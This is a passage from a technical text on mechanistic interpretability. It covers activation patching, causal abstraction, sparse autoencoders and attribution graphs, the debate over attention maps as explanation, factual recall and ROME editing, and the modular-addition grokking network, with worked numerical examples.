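where α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to average the activations over two sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. In a talk entitled *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse describe building such a vector from questions that call for memory, such as the capital of the USA, and questions that call for reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3. Adding or removing it is meant to strengthen or weaken the model's reasoning. The weak spot is easy to see, since the two sets of questions differ in other ways too. One of them probably contains many more numbers.

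Successful steering shows that a direction is enough to push the model's behaviour one way at the strength used. It is much weaker evidence of how the model uses that direction on ordinary prompts. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum changed how Claude described itself, but no ordinary prompt would produce that state.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one the model computed on another prompt, so the researcher does not have to invent a value. The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt about Dallas and stores the activations. The second run uses an altered prompt that differs only in having "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". In the third run, the researcher uses the Oakland prompt again but overwrites one activation with its value from the Dallas run.

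Suppose the score is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento", with these invented results:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt (Dallas) | 3 |
| Altered prompt (Oakland) | −1 |
| Altered prompt with one activation from the Dallas run | 2 |

The share of the effect that the patch restores is

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

or 75%. The copied activation is nearly sufficient, in this context, to turn the Californian answer into the Texan one.

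The percentage depends on the choice of score. If only these two answers were possible, the probability of "Austin" would be 0.95 in the clean run, 0.27 in the altered run and 0.88 after patching. By that measure, the patch restores about 89% of the effect. Barez and colleagues warn that the formula becomes erratic when the clean and altered scores are close together, and can give values above 100% or below zero.

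Copying in the other direction, from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, tests whether the state is necessary. If the patch lowers the score from 3 to 1, it removes half of the effect. The two figures can differ because the Dallas run may have another route to "Austin" that the patch leaves intact.

Patching can also restore a high percentage without showing that the model represented Texas. Patching the embedding of "Dallas" would restore 100% because it turns one prompt into the other, and so would patching the last layer's vector at the final position, which already determines the answer. One way to test what a promising activation stands for is to copy it into a different prompt, such as "Fact: the largest city in the state containing Oakland is". If it stands for Texas, the answer should change from Los Angeles to Houston, whereas there is no reason to expect Houston if it stands for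 "Austin". A question about Oakland itself, such as who its mayor is, should keep its original answer. Otherwise, the activation may still stand for the city of Dallas.

Patching can also test for mediation, or whether one component affects the answer through another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces patching to mediation analysis, which other researchers used in 2020 to follow gender bias through a transformer's layers. Path patching is a finer version that changes only what one component sends to another. Researchers can use it to test whether an early head affects the answer through a particular later layer or by some other route.

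Large models have too many connections to test by hand. One automated method, ACDC, works backwards from the output and discards each connection that makes little difference when patched. Because ACDC needs a forward pass for every connection, researchers often use edge attribution patching instead, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. These estimates assume that a change's effect is proportional to its size, so they are best used to choose which connections to test directly. According to Barez and colleagues, the circuits that researchers find typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

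### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching can show that a location matters without showing what the network computes there. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore start by writing down a complete algorithm that the network might implement. For a network that adds three numbers, the hypothesis might be that it computes S = x + y at some location and then adds z. An interchange intervention replaces the activation at that location with the one from a second input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should then output the second input's x + y plus the first input's z.

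With (1, 2, 3) as the main input and (4, 5, 6) as the second, different hypotheses predict different totals:

| What the location holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| x alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The finished total | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

An output of 12 is informative because neither input produces it alone. A single match could still be a coincidence, so the researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs.

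If the network agrees with the algorithm under every such swap, for every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect as changing that part. The algorithm leaves out most of the network's detail, as a good explanation should, but it must match the effects of interventions, which is a much stronger requirement than producing the same answers on ordinary inputs.

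*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the theory with a task about two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The answer is "false" for both (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), where only the first pair matches, and (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), where only the second does. If a network computes whether each pair matches as a separate step, copying the activation that holds the first pair's result from the second input's run into the first input's run should leave the network with two mismatches and change its answer to "true". That change would be hard to explain if the activation carried the final answer, because the answer was "false" in both original runs.

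Real networks rarely match the algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* therefore describes work on large models as a search for approximate causal abstraction. If the algorithm predicts no change of output for 90% of the swaps, a location that the network never uses will still score about 90%, so the informative swaps are those that should change the answer.

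In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues tried the method on BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words like "every", "no" and "not". BERT got 88.5% of the test items right, against 46.3% for an LSTM, an older kind of network. The researchers took 14 intermediate variables from a logical algorithm for the task and looked for each in 11 of BERT's layers. They found that BERT partly followed the algorithm's structure, but they found no sign that the LSTM did. BERT's accuracy alone could have suggested that it followed the whole algorithm.

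These searches are harder when a variable isn't confined to its own set of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* describes a network trained on the shapes task whose algorithm wasn't apparent from the weights but became visible after a learned rotation of the activation space. The rotation was found with distributed alignment search, which looks for a rotation that makes swaps behave as predicted. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates the idea with a two-input logical network. Setting one hidden value to 1.34 instead of −0.34 raises the output from −1.2 to 0.48, which flips the answer to "true", just as setting the matching variable does. The search has to be limited to simple mappings, because a flexible enough mapping can fit an algorithm to a network with random weights.

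### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The methods so far work best when the researcher already has a candidate to look for. Sparse autoencoders produce candidates without one. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input, and a sparse one has to do so with few active parts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the standard form:

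a = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = aW_dec + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

Here x is an activation vector from the language model, and a is a much longer list of feature activations. The function σ is an activation function such as ReLU. Each row of W_dec is a direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions whose features are active. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the total feature activation.

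Suppose λ is 0.1. A reconstruction from two features with activations 2 and 1 and an error of 0.2 has a loss of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A perfect reconstruction from six features, each with activation 1, has a loss of 0.6. Training minimizes the loss, so it selects the first reconstruction, which is slightly inaccurate but easier to interpret. This trade-off lets the method separate concepts that share neurons, but it also always leaves some of the activation unexplained. People or other language models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

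A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the network and leaves out how the next layer transforms it. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, again using a sparse set of features, and so gives a readable substitute for the computation itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went further with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

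ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)a(1) + D(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

where a(1) holds the feature activations at layer 1, and D(1→ℓ) translates them into a contribution to the output of layer ℓ. A feature that would otherwise reappear at ten successive layers can then appear once, which makes the resulting diagrams much shorter.

### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model by swapping a model's MLP layers for the transcoder's features and keeping the original attention layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features. The replacement's accuracy in imitating the original is known more precisely for a smaller 18-layer model, where the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded very easy predictions.

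That isn't good enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a local version for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the local version gives exactly the same output as the original model, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph can show that something unexplained influenced the answer but not where it came from.

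With these parts fixed, the strength of a connection between two features is the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight. If a "Digital" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "say D" feature is 1.5, the connection has strength 3. The connections into a feature add up to its total input, which determines whether it is active and how strongly. The full graph has nodes for input tokens, active features, errors and likely output tokens, and it can have millions of connections even for a short prompt.

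A pruning procedure then estimates how much each node influences the output, directly and through other nodes, and removes the least influential. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so Ameisen and colleagues group similar ones by hand. For example, when the model had to abbreviate the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate this step, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

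The diagram for the acronym has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initials, and from those features to "DAG". The diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on that model by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Suppressing a word's features this way weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened a group of features that promotes words starting with "DA".

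Some of this agreement is automatic, because the technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph. For each group in the acronym test, the researchers also picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important check. Fixing the attention patterns also means that a graph can show what information moved from "Dallas" to the last position but not why the attention heads attended to that word. Researchers outside Anthropic can use the open-source library *circuit-tracer* to run the same kind of analysis on models that have trained transcoders.

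### The strongest practical design

The best experiments make it hard for a wrong explanation to succeed, partly by fixing the interpretation early. Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, so they couldn't relabel a feature as "Texas" after seeing what it did. Researchers should also choose the layer, intervention strength and prompts in advance, since each gives them another chance to find a setting that produces the expected effect. These precautions are especially important because Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

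The explanation should also predict a particular new answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas run and activated California features taken from the Oakland run, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state whose features the researchers had activated.

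Matched random controls show how often an arbitrary change of similar size would produce the predicted answer. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each intervention with the same operation on random components of equal size. For the state swap, a fair control would change the same number of features, in the same layers and by a similar amount. Suppose the real swap gives the predicted capital on 80 of 100 prompts, while random changes destroy the original answer on 30 and give the predicted capital on one. The random changes would look fairly powerful if we counted destroyed answers, but they almost never produce the predicted capital.

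Finally, the intervention should leave unrelated abilities alone. Barez and colleagues measure this by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If a swap moves the score for state capitals by 3 and the scores for translation and arithmetic by 0.5 each, its specificity is 3/(3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. The controls shouldn't include questions about a state's governor or largest city, because those answers should also change if the swapped features represent the state. Predicting those changes in advance tests whether the model reuses the same representation.

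## Does attention show what an answer was based on?

An attention map displays the weights of one attention head, usually by shading the words of the prompt. If a head at the end of the Dallas prompt gave most of its weight to "Dallas", the map would shade that word darkly, and a reader might naturally conclude that the model based its answer on that word. Researchers have often presented such maps as explanations, partly because the model already computes the weights.

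### The two jobs of a head

Elhage and colleagues multiply a head's query and key matrices together, and likewise its value and output matrices. This leaves one matrix for where the head attends and one for what it moves. Without the scaling by √d, the formulas are

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

contribution(i, j) = weight(i, j) × W_OV x_j

where x_i is the residual stream at the position that receives information and x_j is the stream at the position that supplies it. Softmax turns the scores into weights. An attention map shows these weights and leaves out W_OV altogether.

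In very small models, this split between the two matrices causes characteristic errors. If a single head in a one-layer model raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise those of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its first matrix determines how strongly "in" and "at" attend to "keep". Its second matrix then raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", whether "in" or "at" is attending.

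### Induction heads

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Some of its heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", but a map of their weights doesn't explain why they chose that word over "sad". Elhage and colleagues had found a mechanism for such repetitions in 2021, in two-layer transformers without MLP layers, and named the heads involved induction heads. Applied to this prompt, it has three steps:

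1. At "Sally", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and records in the residual stream that it was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches positions that follow an "Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally".
3. The induction head's value and output matrices copy what they find there and raise the score for "Sally".

The second step uses the result of the first, so the mechanism needs at least two layers. It also works for arbitrary tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. Few people would call repeating a name reasoning, but the record that "Aunt" came before "Sally" is therefore an intermediate result of a kind that the mechanism can also produce for other tokens.

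In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) confirmed the outline in Claude 3.5 Haiku but found that the heads also match on meaning. They match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the features for such names from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts. Another head in the same model matches sounds. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) observed it attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and then copying the line break.

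Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later ones. Their evidence was causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) revised this claim in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, which compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. They gave 12 models ten worked examples per prompt and ablated each kind of head while sparing the strongest heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little harm as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads did far more.

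The two teams also used different measures. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more by that measure in all but the smallest models. Induction heads can be indispensable for plain repetition. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads made little difference.

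### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a longer chain of attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

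At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. Induction heads, which are known for copying, instead contribute to this signal here. At the final "to", another group of heads attends to the second "John" and moves the signal to the "to" position. There it enters the queries of later heads, called name movers, and lowers their attention to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it.

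On average, the name movers give the right name an attention weight of 0.59, so a map of their attention accurately highlights "Mary". The map doesn't show that the model picks Mary over John because "John" occurs twice. Patching experiments showed that the signal about this repetition mainly contains the position of the first "John", rather than the name itself. Changing the recorded position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the heads that bring the signal forward, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much.

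The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and it preserved 87% of the logit difference when the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. They left the MLP layers intact and did not explain what those layers do, although the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer. The circuit is also an incomplete account of the heads. Ablating all the name movers in the full model lowered the difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 logits.

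The explanation predicted a new error. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating "Mary", the correct answer, should make it answer wrongly more often. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) later traced redundant paths that the original analysis had missed. Work with sparse autoencoders suggests that the position signal actually tracks whether a name came before or after "and".

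### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention maps, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), was about recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running state. Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks with a single attention layer on tasks such as judging film reviews. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

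Attention weights did not reliably match another measure of word importance, and changing them did not reliably change the output. On film reviews from IMDb, the correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers then kept the rest of each trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for very different weights that moved the output by at most 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and an alternative set highlighted "was", yet the network's output stayed at 0.01. Diabetes diagnoses were an exception, since a few words determined the positive cases and moving attention away from them changed the answer.

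Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, after disconnecting the part of the network that normally computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, though the weights usually couldn't differ from the original ones as much as Jain and Wallace's had. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave both models' weights to a simple network that processed each word in isolation, to test whether the weights picked out useful words. The table shows F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy and have a maximum of 1.

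| Task | Equal weights | Original model's weights | Second model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short review sentences | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter, and the substitutes were much worse except on the anaemia task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on two news tasks the recurrent network did almost as well with equal weight on every word, so those tasks provide little evidence about attention either way.

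Both teams accepted that the same predictions can come with very different attention weights, but they disagreed about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies the words responsible for the output, and they thought an equally good alternative explanation would undermine it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be one explanation among several, and that a plausible account is enough for some purposes.

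Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that a second model with different weights doesn't make the first model's attention map wrong. But Jain and Wallace's cruder experiment is harder to dismiss, because a single network's output barely depended on which words received the weight. As they suggest, this is probably because a recurrent network's state at each word can already contain information from the others. The state at "was" may include the negative judgment from "waste". *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends saliency methods for simply ranking the input words by importance, since they were designed for that purpose.

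### Why a large weight can have little influence

An attention head can give a token a large weight and take almost nothing from it. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measure the length of each token's contribution, which is its weight times ‖W_OV x_j‖, the length of the vector the head computes from that token. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4, five times as much. In BERT, the marker that separates passages received large weights but contributed little because its vectors were short.

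Newer language models do something similar with the first token of the prompt, which is then called an attention sink. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it sometimes receives 20–50% of a head's attention even when it is a meaningless start marker. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In five open-weight models, the value vector at the sink was typically 3–10 times shorter than the others in the same head (*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, 2026), so attending to the sink adds very little to the head's output.

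Sinks may not always be inert. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites an argument that sinks encode global information that affects the output. In a text model that starts every prompt with the same marker, the vector at that marker can't carry information about the prompt, because the mask hides all later tokens from it. The share of attention the marker receives can still vary with the prompt.

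Attention is also hard to interpret because a position contains more than its own token once earlier heads have written to it. In a text about a trip to Zambia that also mentions the Ivory Coast, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head responds when a place doesn't fit with others. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone reading only the attention map would probably have dismissed the original weight as noise.

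A single attention head can also do unrelated jobs. Another head in the same study links line breaks, joins the pieces of long words and connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, so its behavior on one prompt doesn't reliably predict its behavior on the next.

### Explaining attention through features

The attribution graphs described earlier hold attention patterns fixed and so can't explain them. Kamath and colleagues filled this gap by writing the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features and multiplying out the score:

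score = Σ a_m b_n (f_mᵀ W_QK g_n) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_m and b_n are the activations of query feature f_m and key feature g_n. If a query feature for "needs an answer" has activation 2, a key feature for "correct answer" has activation 3 and the matrix gives the pair a value of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A pair with a negative value lowers the score. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, also look for the few directions that cause a head to attend to a token.

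Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" They found no clear sign of the process they had expected, in which the model works out the colour of bananas and compares it with "yellow". Instead, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they don't. Each group writes a different feature. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads help check 18 + 5 = 23, again apparently without first computing the sum. Correctly judging a statement is therefore weak evidence that the model derived the answer itself.

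The scores still don't fully explain the weights, because the softmax normalizes across positions, so a high score at one position can lower the weight at another. Other heads may also compensate when researchers alter a few, as the backup heads did in GPT-2.

### When a head attends to the wrong option

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applied this analysis to 129 two-option questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, it answered 62 correctly (48.1%).

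The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the statement doesn't seem to have changed which option the model represented as true. But the attention heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong option, so it also doesn't seem that they selected the right one and a later layer reversed the choice.

Anthropic traced the problem to the attention scores in those heads. "Correct answer" keys still interacted with "needs an answer" queries as usual, which raised attention to the right option. But a query-side feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative interacted negatively with key-side features that detect harm. This lowered attention to the right option, sometimes below that of the wrong one. The negative interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features, while the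 refusal feature hardly interacted with the "correct answer" features.

Anthropic describes these findings as preliminary. Accuracy near chance seems to fit interference between two signals better than a strategy of consistently finding the right answer and giving the other one. Either way, a map of these heads would correctly show that they drew on the wrong option, but a reader could easily conclude that the model believed that option was right.

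### What a map can contribute

Suppose a head at the end of the Dallas prompt gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.9. If an earlier MLP layer has written "Texas" at the "Dallas" token, the head may be moving "Texas" to the end of the prompt for later layers to use. Or it may be moving a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin". The attention map would look the same in both cases, and also if the vector the head moved were too small to affect the answer.

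A weight of zero is more informative, because it guarantees that this head took nothing from that position. But the word at that position may still have influenced the answer through another head, or through another position that received information from it earlier. Attention maps are most useful for choosing which heads and positions to patch. To find out whether the head moved "Texas", a researcher has to examine the head's output vector and test what happens when that vector changes.

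## What do the learned parameters contain?

A model that answers the Dallas prompt correctly gets "Austin" from its parameters. The parameters could contain the answer itself, as a link between particular words, or a procedure for working it out. Researchers first looked for stored facts in the MLP layers, which contain most of the parameters.

### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote the MLP formula as a sum over neurons. Without the constant terms, it is

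MLP(x) = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + …

where f is the ReLU. A neuron's key k is the pattern that activates it, and its value v is what it then adds to the residual stream. (These keys and values are separate from those of attention heads.)

The researchers studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to meaning, such as passages about television shows or passages that end partway through a time range, like "between 3 pm and 7".

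The values were harder to interpret as stored answers. In the upper layers, the word that a value promoted most matched the next word in the passage that most strongly activated its key up to 3.5% of the time. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons don't simply pair a pattern with its next word. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and for at least 68% of inputs, the layer's top word wasn't the top word of any single neuron.

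The formula fits any MLP of this kind, including one that carries out a calculation, so it can't show on its own that a layer stores facts. It is still useful for interpreting neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that people can interpret these memories almost as well as the features that sparse autoencoders find.

### How a model recalls one fact

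Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed single facts through GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the models completed with "Apple". For a fact about a person, recall has three steps:

1. The model assembles the name at its last token. "Pietro Mennea" may be split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and only the last piece can draw on all the others. Early MLP layers then add attributes of the person there. For Joe Montana, the vector in GPT-J came to encode "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", among others.
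2. Information about what the prompt is asking for reaches the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers use that information to fetch the right attribute from the name.

To test the first step, the researchers used the logit lens to list the 50 highest-ranked words at the subject's name, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50% in the later layers. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

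They tested the later steps by blocking attention from the last position over several adjacent layers. This lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60% when they blocked attention to the name, and by 35–45% when they blocked attention to the rest of the prompt. The second effect occurred at earlier layers, which fits the proposed order. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position. In those cases the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average at the name, so attention was selecting it from many candidates.

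Attention heads can store facts too, as well as MLP layers. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the matrices of at least one attention head already linked the name to the answer. Recall therefore combines stored associations with a procedure for selecting among them, which works for many people and many questions. One such recall would be enough to get from Dallas to Texas, but finding the capital of Texas takes a second fact.

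### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model recalls a fact (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end with "Seattle". For the altered run, they used the same prompt but added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model could no longer identify the subject.

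Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention outputs. This suggested that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve the fact at that token.

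The researchers then tried to replace facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second MLP matrix W as a memory that turns a key vector k into a value vector Wk. To make the Space Needle retrieve "Paris", ROME averages the MLP activations at the end of the name over several contexts to get a key k\*, and searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes W to

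W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C records how keys are usually distributed, which helps to protect other memories. In a two-dimensional example with C equal to the identity matrix, suppose W leaves every vector unchanged and the edit should send (1, 0) to (0, 3). The new matrix does so and still leaves (0, 1) alone. But it sends (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the edited key, to (0, 2.6). An edit can therefore spill over to subjects with similar keys.

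In tests on 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one in essentially every edited prompt and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it assigned the higher probability to the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text saying he was known for inventing the first vaccine, so the edit affected more than the edited sentence.

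However, the edits worked in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that ROME's edits also did much worse on synonyms, and argued that they change brittle patterns of words more than factual knowledge.

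Meng and colleagues took successful editing to confirm their tracing results, since both pointed to the middle layers on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing locates that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

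Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation in tests of other editing methods, success on paraphrases, and attempts to erase or strengthen facts. Its weak predictive power therefore can't be due only to ROME's 99% average success at layer 6, which left little variation to predict.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Tracing may still show which states carry a fact during a forward pass, but a successful edit at a layer isn't evidence that the original fact was stored there.

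### A network that learned to add

Researchers understand one small network's parameters far better than those of any large model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, so the answer is 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, which it learned to answer after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

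The trained network treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, define w = 2πk/113, and let the number a correspond to the angle wa. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

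   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output matrices combine these with fixed values of cos(wc) and sin(wc):

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. The network adds up these scores for five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With k = 14, the number 55 is 92/113 of the way around a circle and 71 is 90/113 of the way. Together they make 182/113, or one full turn plus 69/113, which is where 13 lies. Adding 113 to a number adds a whole number of turns, so numbers with the same remainder land at the same point. The score cos(w(a + b − c)) therefore reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer among the numbers from 0 to 112.

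A single value of k can leave very little margin between the right answer, 13, and a wrong one. At k = 14, the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998 because it is 1/113 of a turn away from 13, which scores 1. At the other four values, 21 scores about −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five values count equally, the total is about 1.40 for 21 and 5 for 13.

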